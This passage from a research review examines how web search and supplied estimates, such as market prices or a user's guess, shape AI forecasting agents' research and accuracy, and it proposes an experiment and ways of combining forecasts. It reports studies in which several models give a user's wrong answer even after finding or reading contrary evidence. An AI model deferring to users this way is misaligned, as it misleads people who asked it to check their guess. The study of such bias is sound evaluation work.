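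Alur and colleagues estimated that only 1.65% of their search results contained later information. This figure counts results, while the other counts questions, so the two conflict less than they seem to. If each result independently had a 1.65% chance of containing a leak, an agent that saw 100 results would see at least one leak about four times in five. Removing every response that an automated detector flagged changed the agent's score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161, but a manual check of 502 search traces found that the detector had caught 16 leaks and missed nine. The measured gains from search on past questions may therefore be somewhat too high, but leaks can't explain the live result.

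### Why search sometimes makes a forecast worse

According to the formula, research never worsens a calibrated forecaster's expected score, but real agents make mistakes with what they find. If the evidence justifies a forecast of *q* and the agent gives a different one, the squared difference is added to its expected score. The net gain from research is therefore the variance of *q* minus the average squared mistake. In the resignation example, an agent that missed the justified forecast by 17 percentage points each time would lose the whole gain of 0.03.

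*TimeSeek* ran ten models with and without search, at five points between each market's opening and closing. Its skill score is 1 minus the model's Brier score divided by the market's, so 0 means equal to the market and higher is better. Search raised every model's overall skill score, by between 0.14 and 0.59, but in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time point, the model did better without search.

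The effect of search varied greatly by subject. It improved all ten models' scores on macroeconomics, by 0.96 on average, and on sports, by 0.39, but hurt seven of the ten on politics. GPT-5.2 almost matched the market on politics without search, scoring −0.005, but scored −0.484 with it. The paper suggests that political outcomes depend on information that is hard to find on the public web. That would explain why search didn't help, but not why it made forecasts worse, unless the agent also drew the wrong conclusions from what it did find. With only 30 markets per subject, a few confident mistakes could also have produced the drop, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

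Search seemed to help most just before the market closed, with gains in skill score of 0.73 to 1.71, compared with −0.08 to 0.21 just after it opened. Some of this contrast arises because the skill score divides the model's improvement by the market's Brier score. Lowering the model's Brier score by 0.05 adds 0.25 to its skill if the market's score is 0.20, but 1.0 if the market's score is 0.05. Markets usually become more accurate as they near their close, which inflates the late gains.

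*TimeSeek* also relied on date filters, so some of its searches may have returned leaked outcomes. But leaks can't have dominated the results. An agent that knew the outcome should have done very well even at the opening, yet every model did much worse than the market just before the close.

For Claude Opus 4.5, the paper also compares skill with the number of searches:

| Searches | Skill score | Share of Claude's forecasts |
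|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | −0.811 | 6% |
| 4–7 | 0.109 | 20% |
| 8–12 | 0.007 | 32% |
| 13 or more | −0.115 | 42% |

Claude decided how much to search, so four to seven searches may not be the best number even though forecasts in that range scored best. Claude may have searched more when a question was confusing and less when the answer seemed obvious. The low score for one to three searches could come from near-certain markets, where Claude's skill score was −0.692 overall because the market is so hard to beat there. To find the best number, an experimenter would have to set the number of searches at random.

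### Finding evidence and using it

Liptay and colleagues tried to separate the quality of an agent's research from the quality of its judgment. Four models first did their own research on the study's questions. Then each received the same prewritten research summaries and made forecasts without searching.

Their scoring splits the Brier score into two parts that match the two terms above. Refinement is the variance of the justified probabilities across questions, so it measures how much useful information the forecasts contain, and higher is better. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the forecasts and how often the events actually happened, and lower is better. Liptay and colleagues report these figures, with the result for the agent's own research first in each pair:

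| Model | Brier score | Refinement | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 / 0.153 | 0.073 / 0.061 | 0.005 / 0.015 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 / 0.141 | 0.067 / 0.069 | 0.012 / 0.012 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 / 0.156 | 0.057 / 0.068 | 0.010 / 0.026 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 / 0.163 | 0.039 / 0.056 | 0.003 / 0.020 |

Opus was the most accurate when the models did their own research, but Gemini overtook it when they all had the same evidence summaries, so Opus's lead came from better research. The other three models got more useful information from the summaries than from their own research. For GPT-5.4, the better information improved its score by 0.011, but poorer calibration worsened it by 0.016, so it did slightly worse overall. Liptay and colleagues could not explain why its calibration declined.

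Better instructions could improve a forecast as much as better research. A longer prompt with forecasting advice improved Gemini's score on the same summaries from 0.141 to 0.129 (lower is better), a larger gain than Alur and colleagues got from their best search setup. The same prompt made no difference to Opus when it did its own research.

Tao and colleagues also found that the evidence mattered more than the model. They gave every model the saved search results and allowed no further searching. Changing the search service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. Where the models fell furthest behind the market, missing public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did. An agent that is missing information needs different searches rather than better reasoning. For example, one agent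 made 17 searches about the Brazilian bill without coming across the climate summit.

Searching turns up little on some questions. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents designed research experiments and forecast the outcomes after doing their own reading and searching. A second copy of the model, which saw only the original paper and the registered plans, forecast them about equally well. The two Brier scores differed by 0.006, well within the margin of error, and both were better than the base rate's score of 0.240. Nobody had run these experiments before, so the web may have had little to add to the paper and the plans.

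### More searches or better ones

One search is usually not enough. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays past news in order, found that GPT-5.5 had a very poor Brier skill score when it could make only one query. It also found that an agent that kept revising its forecasts without new evidence became more and more confident, whereas a calibrated forecaster would have left them unchanged.

Beyond that, the purpose of the searches seems to matter more than their number. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) compared two ways of using GPT-5.4 on 37 Polymarket events. In one, the agent searched freely and then built a quantitative model from what it found. In the other, it built the model first and then searched for the numbers the model needed. The second method averaged 11.7 searches instead of 23.9, and its initial estimates scored 0.080 instead of 0.088. With so few events, the difference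 in accuracy could be chance, but halving the searches didn't do much harm.

Bots that did more work seem to have scored better. In Metaculus's *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey*, 39 developers described their bots from the autumn 2025 tournament, 29 of which had won prizes. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, reports that the winners used about 28 model calls per question and the others 7 (p = 0.022). The number of research sources had a 0.42 correlation with the total score. Among the winners, the top 15 spent about $1.40 per question, compared with $0.50 in the bottom half.

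These figures can't show that more research caused the better scores. Developers chose their own designs, and those who paid for more calls may also have tested their bots more carefully. Every developer who reported at least 80 hours of work won a prize. Reliability matters a lot in these tournaments. One bot lost 80 points on a single question because of a units error, and about 150 points by missing ten questions. A careful developer would avoid such losses and might also happen to connect a second news source. Winners also usually divided their calls between research, forecasting, criticism and aggregation, so the extra calls weren't all for research.

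The pattern was weaker in the next survey. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* covers the spring 2026 tournament and bases its correlations on bots that answered at least 100 questions. The correlation with the average score was 0.19 for research sources, 0.20 for model calls and 0.17 for cost. None of the 33 features was significantly linked to performance after a correction for multiple tests. With about 40 bots in each survey, the fall from 0.42 to 0.19 could be due to chance. The spring analysis also used average scores instead of totals, so bots no longer gained just by answering more questions.

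FutureSearch ran something closer to an experiment, using 1,907 questions that had already resolved. It kept the model, the prompt and the questions the same, and replaced its own agent program with the one supplied by the model's developer. For GPT-5.5, the developer's program improved the score by 0.009 (p < 0.001) at about four times the cost. For Claude Opus 4.8, the same change made no significant difference at high reasoning effort (p = 0.26), and at maximum effort it made the score 0.007 worse (p = 0.04). The programs differ in several ways, including how many turns the agent gets and whether it can search in parallel, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of research. But it does show that testing one model isn't enough to tell whether the extra spending would be worthwhile for another.

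## Does a supplied estimate make an agent research less?

An agent that starts with a good estimate is sometimes right to stop early. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives forecasting agents randomly assigned estimates and counts their searches, so it is still unknown whether an estimate makes them stop early. *TimeSeek* hid market prices from its agents to prevent anchoring, so it couldn't measure the prices' effect. The closest evidence comes from agents that looked up facts after receiving a suggested answer.

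### Counting the searches

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gave search agents 100 hard factual questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Some runs began with a hint, an earlier message that offered a best guess and admitted to being unsure. The wrong hints were mostly answers that the same model had given without searching. Each agent had up to 20 rounds of tool calls. These are the results for two open models:

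| Model | Hint | Average searches | Correct answers | Answers that matched the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | None | 15.21 | 29% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5 | Wrong | 14.82 | 26% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 | Correct | 13.26 | 46% | 2% |
| Nemotron | None | 8.38 | 13% | 3% |
| Nemotron | Wrong | 8.70 | 19% | 21% |
| Nemotron | Correct | 8.52 | 34% | 1% |

A wrong hint hardly changed how much either agent searched. With a correct hint, Qwen3.5 ran about two fewer searches (13%) but retrieved more of the pages that contained the answer. It probably searched less because a correct guess is quicker to confirm, not because it gave up early.

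The wrong hint also made little difference to which pages Qwen3.5 retrieved. Between a run with the hint and a run without it, 63.87% of the retrieved pages appeared in only one of the two, compared with 63.77% between two runs without the hint. Even so, both agents gave the hinted answer more often when they had the hint. In eight of the ten runs where Qwen3.5 gave the hinted answer, it had retrieved a page with the right answer, but it opened that page in only three. Nemotron never retrieved such a page in the 21 runs where it gave the hinted answer, so it may have fallen back on the hint when its search failed.

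The 20-round limit could be hiding some of the effect. Qwen3.5 averaged 15 searches, which means many of its runs must have come close to the limit, leaving little or no room for a hint to lengthen them. The questions were also so hard that the agents usually had good reason to keep searching.

Actual evidence had a much larger effect than a hint on how much Qwen3.5 searched. In a smaller experiment with 25 questions, Pagadala and colleagues put the decisive passage into the model's instructions. It then made about eight searches, roughly half as many as in the other conditions, whether or not it also had a wrong hint. In 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron had the decisive passage from the start but still searched until it reached the limit and returned no answer.

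Another experiment removed the search tools and gave four models passages that contained the answer, so a hint could only affect how they used the evidence, which a count of searches doesn't measure. Nemotron answered 73.2% of the questions correctly with no hint, 57.2% after an earlier message had confidently stated a wrong answer, and 40.3% when a user insisted on it. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b hardly changed after the confident message, but fell from 94.9% to 82.4% when the user insisted, more often because it declined to answer than because it agreed with the user. Qwen3.5 and Gemma lost at most 3.5 points.

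### With a market price in view

Two benchmarks come closer to forecasting because they supply a real probability. In *JockeyBench* (2026), AI agents write programs that forecast horse races. A preregistered comparison on 324 races tested five models with and without the betting odds. When the agents could see the odds, their forecasts became almost identical to the market's, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 0.30 to 0.01 nats. None of the programs used the horses' past results.

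This is the clearest sign that a supplied probability can lead an agent to research less. But the agents processed a dataset instead of searching the web, and because the odds were real, we can't tell from the comparison what the agents would have done with a bad estimate.

It also isn't clear that ignoring past results was a mistake. Four of the five models beat the odds they saw, by 0.003 to 0.013 nats, but only by recalibrating them. The final odds before each race beat every model, by 0.04 to 0.06 nats. The odds the models saw therefore lacked some information, but it may have been late news that studying past results would not have revealed.

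*Do Your Own Research* (2026) gave forecasting agents tools for looking up market prices. Their forecasts moved towards the crowd's, but none of the agents reliably beat the crowd. Withholding the price worsened the Brier scores of frontier models by 0.055 to 0.075. In one published search trace, however, the agent never called the price tools it had. Because an agent with access to a price may never look it up, an experiment on supplied estimates has to put the number in the prompt.

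A supplied belief doesn't have to be a number. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) asked three commercial agents to analyse simulated market data and decide whether returns were predictable. The agents received identical data, but some prompts included a sentence about what earlier research had found. These are the shares of runs that concluded that returns were predictable:

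| Agent | Told that success is very unlikely | Told nothing | Told that research indicates a real signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

Some movement is reasonable, since earlier research is evidence. The optimistic sentence also led to more false discoveries in data with no signal, but a good Bayesian would also make more false discoveries if they believed the sentence.

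One detail does suggest an effect on the research itself. The simulated data contained a flaw that an agent could exploit to make better predictions. Terra exploited it in 19 runs with the neutral prompt, 17 with the optimistic prompt, and only five with the skeptical prompt. Perhaps an agent that expects to find nothing doesn't look as hard. But the experiment wasn't about effort, and the agent might instead have found the flaw and been more reluctant to trust it.

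### A wrong guess from the user

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, by Xiao and Yu, is the most detailed study of how a starting guess affects a search. They generated 1,000 small collections of fictional documents, so that no model could know the answers from training. Each collection had 19 to 29 documents, typically of 17 or 18 words. Agents could search by keyword, which returned up to three titles with short snippets, or open a document in full. Each search and each opened document counted towards a fixed budget, and an agent that used it up had to answer.

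In the experiment closest to testing a supplied estimate, the agent could make up to eight calls. One question asked who wrote the fictional Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three documents from the time supported the right author, Dagny Vantiel, and three later ones wrongly named Maren Corvane. In one version of the prompt, the user added, "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure", and asked the agent to check.

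Xiao and Yu compared the same 200 questions with and without the wrong guess. They recorded whether the search results included any document supporting the right answer (the counter-evidence) and whether the agent opened one. All figures are falls in percentage points, so a negative number is an improvement:

| Model | Fall in accuracy | Fall in retrieving counter-evidence | Fall in opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
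| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

The small improvements for the last three models are within the margin of error. A tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned too many empty responses for a fair comparison.

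The two GPT models went wrong mostly at the search stage. Luna retrieved counter-evidence in 76% of trials without the guess and 20.5% with it. The share of its queries that named the wrong candidate rose from 14% without the guess to 79% with it. Sol, the stronger of the two models, behaved in much the same way, so its greater general ability did not prevent the problem.

When given the guess, Qwen3-Next usually found the counter-evidence but didn't read it. When its results included a document containing counter-evidence, it opened one 39% of the time with the guess and 77% without it.

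Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax retrieved counter-evidence about as often with the guess as without it, but with the guess they were more likely to give the user's answer after reading that evidence. In trials where GLM-5 opened counter-evidence, it gave the wrong candidate 1% of the time without the guess and 25% with it. Haiku's rate rose from 5% to 18%, and MiniMax's from 23% to 45%. These comparisons are fairly reliable for Haiku and GLM-5, because the guess hardly changed how often they opened counter-evidence.

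A correct guess raised accuracy by between 2 and 30.5 points. Luna gained the most from a correct guess and also lost the most from a wrong one. Its tendency to follow the user would raise its average accuracy if users were right more than about 59% of the time (43.5 / (43.5 + 30.5)). An agent can't know in advance how good a particular user's guesses are, but a user who asks it to check a guess presumably wants it to do more than agree.

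Asking the models to state their own hypothesis before searching had much less effect. It changed accuracy by between −6 and +9.5 points, and only one change, an improvement for GLM-5, was statistically significant. This may mean the agents were deferring to the user, not simply sticking to whatever hypothesis they started with. But their own hypotheses also differed from the user's in content, so the comparison doesn't establish this.

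### Would a probability do the same?

Xiao and Yu don't report how many calls the agents made, so their study can show a change in what agents looked for and read, but not whether they researched less.

The search tool probably exaggerated the harm to Luna and Sol. It ranked documents by matching words, so when a query repeated "Maren Corvane", it ranked documents that named her higher. Three documents named her, and the tool returned at most three results, so one such query could return only documents that supported the wrong answer. A modern web search would be more likely to return pages about the Tables that named someone else. Repeating the name was also a natural way to begin, since the user had asked the agent to check it.

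A bare probability might not affect queries in this way, because "I think it's 70%" gives the agent no search terms. When a user adds a reason, as in "70%, because the talks have collapsed", the agent may search for the collapse of the talks. If so, a supplied number would mainly affect when the agent stops researching and how it weighs the evidence, while the reasons given with the number would affect what it searches for.

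Factual questions also differ from forecasts in how research ends. In these collections, an agent could find a document that named the right author, but no document states whether a union will strike next month, so a forecasting agent has to decide when it has read enough. A supplied estimate therefore has more opportunity to shorten the search in forecasting than it had here. The resistance of Sonnet and Opus is also less reassuring for forecasting, because here they could reject the wrong guess by finding a document that clearly contradicted it.

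### Early results and dead ends

The same study tested two other starting points that forecasting agents often meet. One was the order of the search results. The first page always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting the wrong answer and one irrelevant document. Xiao and Yu changed only the order of the two supporting documents. The agent had a budget of three calls, just enough to search once and open both of them.

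Putting the wrong document first increased wrong answers in nine of the ten models, by between 7.6 points for GLM-5 and 66 for MiniMax. For the tenth, Fable 5, missing responses left the direction of the effect uncertain. Almost none of the models were sensitive to order when the prompt contained every document in full, so the effect seems to depend on the agent having to choose what to read. But the agent also saw different amounts of evidence in the two conditions, which could explain part of the difference.

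Opus 5 had not been swayed by the user's wrong guess, but here the order of results raised its rate of wrong answers by 26 percentage points. In the 200 trials where the document supporting the wrong answer came first, Opus opened the one supporting the right answer only 58 times. It never chose the wrong candidate in those 58 trials, but did in 43% of the other 142, or 37% after correcting for answers that only mentioned the wrong name. Stopping too early seems to have caused these errors, although Opus may have skipped the document on questions where the snippets were especially misleading.

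The agents had read two short documents that contradicted each other, so the best answer may have been that they couldn't tell. GLM-5 declined to choose in 89% of trials, which helps explain why the order of the documents affected it so little. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku declined in about two thirds.

The other starting point was a record, included in the prompt, of ten earlier search steps. These steps either followed a false trail or went through irrelevant documents, and were about the same length in both cases. The agent then had 12 calls of its own, and Xiao and Yu recorded whether any of its searches returned mostly documents from the productive trail.

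Qwen3-Next switched to the productive trail in 100% of trials with no history, 87% with the irrelevant history and 23.5% with the false trail. Seven other models switched 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points less often after the false trail than after the irrelevant history, and MiniMax was unaffected. It made no detectable difference whether the prompt described the work as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's.

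When operators ask an agent to update an old forecast, they often pass on last month's notes along with last month's number. Even if the agent doesn't overweight the number, the notes could keep it on the same line of inquiry. An experiment on supplied estimates should therefore leave out such notes or test them separately.

### Telling the agent to look for counter-evidence

Xiao and Yu tried two remedies on six of the models, each an extra line in the agent's instructions. One told it to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. The other told it to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. These are the changes, in percentage points, compared with the wrong guess and no extra instruction:

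| Model | Search against the hypothesis: opened counter-evidence | Search against the hypothesis: accuracy | Read both sides: opened counter-evidence | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
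| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Telling agents to search against the hypothesis worked better than telling them to read both sides for every model that benefited, probably because an agent can only read both sides if it has found both. Luna and Sol often hadn't, because their queries had filled the results with documents supporting the user's candidate. When told to search against the hypothesis, Sol recovered 40 of the 42 points it had lost.

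With the instruction, GLM-5 gained 30.1 points, more than the 21.2 it had lost to the wrong guess, though it opened hardly any more counter-evidence. The instruction must have changed how it handled what it had already read. It may also have helped with more than the guess, since GLM-5 had declined to choose an answer in about a fifth of trials even when it was given no guess.

MiniMax opened more counter-evidence and became less accurate. In the result-order experiment, it had given the wrong answer in 66% of trials even after opening the document that supported the right one, so finding evidence wasn't its main problem. The study doesn't explain why reading more made it less accurate. An operator therefore can't judge such an instruction by checking whether the agent reads more widely.

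The remedies also need to be tested when the user's guess is correct. Xiao and Yu tested them only when the guess was wrong, which is when an instruction to doubt the leading hypothesis is most likely to help. When the starting estimate is a good market price, the same instruction might lead the agent to abandon an accurate forecast.

### From confidence to the decision to search

A supplied estimate could reduce research by making the agent more confident, but only if confident agents search less. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested that link in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, using seven models and 400 trivia questions. They first measured each model's confidence in its answer, either by asking for a probability or by reading the probability the model assigned to its answer being true. In a separate conversation, they asked the same question and offered a search tool. They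 told the model that the tool was reliably correct and to use it only when unsure.

For each model, the researchers sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and calculated the share in each group that the model answered without searching. They then calculated the rank correlation between confidence and that share. A correlation of +1 means that the model searched less with every step up in confidence, and 0 means no consistent relationship. Most correlations were positive but well below 1. They were close to zero for Mistral Small when it stated its confidence in words, and for Llama 3.1 8B when the researchers measured confidence from its internal probabilities.

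In models like these, an estimate that raised confidence might not shorten research much, and a doubtful estimate might not lengthen it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and action when models chose whether to answer a question. The models often had a useful sense of their own uncertainty but kept answering even when the penalty for a wrong answer made it better to abstain.

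The seven models were all from 2024 and 2025, and those that knew more of the answers also tended to use the search tool more consistently. If that trend has continued, current models decide whether to search based more on how confident they are. They would then make fewer unnecessary searches, but a supplied estimate that made them overconfident would also reduce their research more.

In some agents, a supplied estimate could shorten the research by raising the model's stated confidence, because the surrounding program uses that confidence to decide when to stop. In *Hindcast*, the model estimates its confidence after each round of research and names the evidence it still needs. The research ends when confidence is high enough, when new queries turn up little, or when the budget runs out, by default after three rounds. If the program ran a fixed number of rounds instead, the model's confidence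 would not affect the amount of research.

Pal and colleagues also asked models to forecast 366 Metaculus questions, then showed them the crowd's probability as a market price and asked them to bet up to $100. A model that thinks an event is 60% likely should bet on Yes if the price is 45%. Each model bet in line with its own forecast at most 79% of the time, and some did so less than half the time.

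Partial anchoring can't explain this, because a model that moved from 60% to 50% after seeing the price should still have bet on Yes. If it had adopted the price completely, it would have had no reason to prefer either side and might have picked one arbitrarily, since the prompt required a bet. The models may also have produced a different forecast the second time. An experiment on supplied estimates should therefore repeat each question several times in every condition, so that ordinary variation isn't mistaken for an effect of the estimate.

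### Testing a favorite hypothesis

Agents can also search one-sidedly for evidence about hypotheses they came up with themselves. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, and they proposed other triples to find out what it was. The rule was any increasing numbers, but many people guessed something like "numbers that go up by two" and tried 8, 10, 12, which fits both. Only a triple that breaks the guess but fits the rule, such as 1, 2, 10, can show that the guess is too narrow.

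In each of 45 turns, a language model stated its current guess at the rule, proposed a triple, and was told whether the triple followed the rule. Jhaveri and colleagues divided the number of triples that contradicted the model's guess by the number that fitted it. Every model's ratio was below 1, so each mostly proposed triples that fitted its guess. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a ratio of 0.66 and found the rule in 73% of games. Models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often.

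More reasoning did not make the tests more balanced. With extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B wrote about 150 times as many tokens per turn and its success rate rose from 33% to 41%. But its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, which means it tested its guess less severely. High token use is therefore no evidence that a forecasting agent has searched in a balanced way.

Two techniques that psychologists developed for people also helped the six models that used extended reasoning. The first is an instruction to take a property of the last triple and try the opposite. The second is an instruction to look for two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. These models' average success rose from 42% to 55% with the first technique and 57% with the second. In models without extended reasoning, the first raised success slightly and the second slightly reduced it.

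The researchers also trained models on answers the models had given to the try-the-opposite prompt, so that they would try the opposite without being prompted. Training on the number game also helped on a different puzzle about which objects switch on a machine, but the prompt helped more on that puzzle.

In the number game, tests that contradict the guess work better because the hidden rules are usually broad. If the real rule were "numbers that go up by two and stay below ten", testing 8, 10, 12 would have exposed the error. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this point, which Klayman and Ha made in 1987. In forecasting too, an agent that suspects a strike is coming can learn a lot by searching for a strike date, because finding none would count against its hypothesis. A query that names the hypothesis is biased only if the agent would treat every likely result as support.

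### The missing experiment

None of these studies can say how a supplied probability changes a forecasting agent's research, but together they suggest how to find out. The experiment should use questions that are still open, so that no search can return the outcome, and that have a busy prediction market, so that a good estimate exists. Each question would go to separate runs of the same agent. One run would receive no estimate, and the others would receive one of three numbers:

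- the current market price, as an accurate estimate
- a number drawn at random
- a misleading estimate, made by moving the market price a long way up or down, with a coin toss to decide which.

The prompt would also attribute the number to a heavily traded market, a user's guess or a random-number generator. The experimenter would assign the source independently of the number. Three numbers and three sources make nine conditions, and the run with no estimate makes ten. Jhang varied the stated source in the same way on factual questions.

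The agent can't tell at the start whether the number is accurate, so its early behavior should depend on the stated source:

| Stated source | Searches, compared with no estimate | Initial weight on the number |
|---|---|---|
| Busy market | Fewer | High |
| User's guess | About the same | Low, unless the user seems well informed |
| Random-number generator | The same | None |

An agent that searches less after seeing a number labeled as random is clearly making a mistake. But an agent that follows a misleading number labeled as a market price may only be trusting its prompt, so its response once its research starts to contradict the number is more informative.

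The budget has to be generous, because with eight calls, or even 20 rounds on a hard question, agents run into the limit and differences in effort disappear. The experimenter would also have to keep market prices out of the search results. Murphy's agent would be convenient because its operator can switch the crowd's estimate on or off and it already blocks the main market sites.

The experiment should measure four outcomes. The first is the amount of research, counted in searches, pages opened and tokens used. The second is the direction of the research. Graders who can't see the supplied number would mark whether each query and opened page favors Yes or No, and the experimenter would compare runs that received a high number with runs that received a low one. The third is how far the final forecast shifts with the supplied number, which the anchoring index measures. The fourth is the Brier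 score once the questions resolve, which shows whether any of these effects made the forecasts worse.

When an agent writes down a running probability, we can see in more detail how its forecast changes, but the record can be misleading. In one of Murphy's traces, the probability stayed at 65% through a series of inconclusive searches, then dropped to 28% when the agent submitted its forecast. Someone who saw only the running estimates would have thought the forecast was stuck at 65%.

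*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) includes a scoring guide that could help graders read the traces. Its criteria include whether an agent stops or changes direction once the evidence becomes repetitive, and whether it revises an earlier forecast in proportion to new evidence. The guide also gives credit for anchoring a probability on a base rate or a market price, so graders would have to leave that item out to avoid rewarding the behavior under study.

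A further step would be to separate the estimate's effect on research from its effect on how the model uses evidence. The experimenter would save everything that the runs without an estimate had read, then give it to new copies of the model that can't search, some with an estimate and some without. Any difference between the two groups' forecasts must come from how they used the evidence. Pagadala and colleagues made a similar comparison on factual questions, using passages they had selected from the benchmark's evidence documents, and Nemotron's large losses appeared in that comparison.

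The number of questions needed depends on the outcome being measured. If the difference in searches between two runs on the same question has a standard deviation of 5, about 200 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting an average cut of one search. Brier scores are noisier. If the difference in score has a standard deviation of 0.15, about 1,760 questions would be needed for the same chance of detecting an average change of 0.010. Liptay and colleagues put the cost of a typical agent's forecast at $0.15 to $0.50, so running all ten conditions once on that many questions would cost about $2,600 to $8,800.

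## Which agent designs limit anchoring, and what do they cost?

Operators have to decide what to show their agents, even though nobody has yet measured how a supplied estimate changes an agent's research. To limit anchoring, they can hide the estimate, spread the work over several runs, make the agent keep better notes, or correct the forecast afterwards. Most developers of these designs wanted to improve accuracy in general, so the evidence about anchoring is mostly indirect.

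### Research first, combine later

The simplest protection against anchoring is to keep the supplied estimate out of the prompt until the agent finishes its research, then use a formula to combine that estimate with the agent's own forecast. The agent can't shorten or slant its research in response to a number it hasn't seen, and the operator decides how much weight the number gets.

Suppose the agent forecasts 20%, the market price is 36%, and past results justify a weight of one third on the agent. The combined forecast is 1/3 × 20% + 2/3 × 36%, or about 31%. If the agent had seen the price and moved halfway towards it, to 28%, the same formula would give about 33%. The final forecast would then be 2.7 points below the price instead of 5.3, so the agent's evidence would count half as much as the operator intended.

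An operator who knew that the agent always moves halfway to the anchor could double the agent's weight to two thirds and get 31% again. But if the size of the pull varies, no single weight will correct for it on every question.

Alur and colleagues' best mixture for busy markets gave their agent about a third of the weight. On ForecastBench's market questions, the agent got 87% of the weight, and the mixture scored 0.079, slightly worse than the agent's own 0.075. But the agent also scored 0.075 when its prompt included the market price. Its forecasts had probably already absorbed the price, so the 87% doesn't show that the price held little useful information. A weight is valid only for agents that work under the same conditions as those used to estimate it.

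The exact weight matters less than one might think. With weight *w* on the agent, the Brier score of the mixture is

*w* × (agent's score) + (1 − *w*) × (market's score) − *w*(1 − *w*) × *D*,

where *D* is the average squared gap between the two forecasts. On the busy markets, the agent scored 0.126 and the market 0.111, so a third of the weight on the agent would give 0.116 without the last term. The actual mixture scored 0.106, which implies that *D* was about 0.045 and that the two forecasts were typically 21 percentage points apart. A plain half-and-half average would then have scored about 0.107, still better than the market alone.

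Varying the weight with the price may help more. The agents in *TimeSeek* worked without market prices, so they made their forecasts independently of them. When Claude Opus 4.5 differed from the market by more than 20 points, it beat the market in 81% of 68 cases where the price was between 40% and 60%, but in only 20% of 81 cases where the price was below 10% or above 90%. The contrast is large, although the cases are not all independent because the study sampled each market five times.

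Averaging log odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), gives an extreme price more influence than a plain average does, without changing the weights. With a third of the weight on the agent, a price of 2% and an agent forecast of 20% combine to 8% in a plain average and 4.5% in log odds. In the earlier example, with a price of 36% and an agent forecast of 20%, the results are 31% and 30%.

The main objection to hiding the market price from the agent is that the price can guide research. An agent that forecasts 20% and then sees a price of 36% has a reason to look for whatever the traders know. On the 76 ForecastBench market questions, the agent scored 0.085 without the price, and the price scored 0.096. If the agent's forecasts differed from the prices as much there as on the busy markets, averaging the two would have scored about 0.079, compared with 0.075 for the agent that saw the price.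 The estimate is rough and 76 questions are too few to establish a difference of 0.004, but seeing the price may have helped more than averaging would have.

An operator could get both benefits by saving a forecast the agent made without seeing the price, then showing it the price and allowing a few more searches to explain any gap between the two. The formula could still use the saved forecast, and the change after the reveal would show how much the price moved the agent. The extra round costs more, and more detail about the market may not help. Murphy let the agent look up 60 days of price history on Polymarket and Manifold, hoping it could judge how much to trust the price, but this seemed to add nothing beyond ordinary web search.

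The agent may find the market price even if the operator blocks the main market sites. The operator also rarely has enough of a user's past guesses to estimate how much weight to give a new one.

### Passing on sources without the numbers

An operator may want to reuse earlier research without passing on the earlier forecast. The organisers of an experiment from around 2020 tried this with people. Forecasters predicted what an independent researcher would conclude about ten claims in a history of the Industrial Revolution, and they posted comments with their sources and reasons. Before the researcher began, the organisers removed every probability and overall judgment from the comments. For example, they cut "Seems more likely to be true than not" from a comment about Britain's legal climate but kept the facts about the English Civil War.

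The researcher spent six hours judging eight of the claims. She then saw the full comments and forecasts and could revise her answers, but she changed none. Perhaps she had already learned everything useful from the sources, or perhaps she was by then anchored on her own answers. Nobody judged the same claims with the numbers visible from the start, so we can't tell from this experiment how much difference removing the numbers made.

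This design mainly protects an AI agent's use of evidence from anchoring. It does little to correct the direction of the agent's research, because the sources carry over any slant in the earlier search. If the first agent looked mostly for signs of an indefinite strike, the second gets sources mostly about indefinite strikes. Removing the numbers also takes an extra model call, and the second agent may still be able to guess them from the remaining text.

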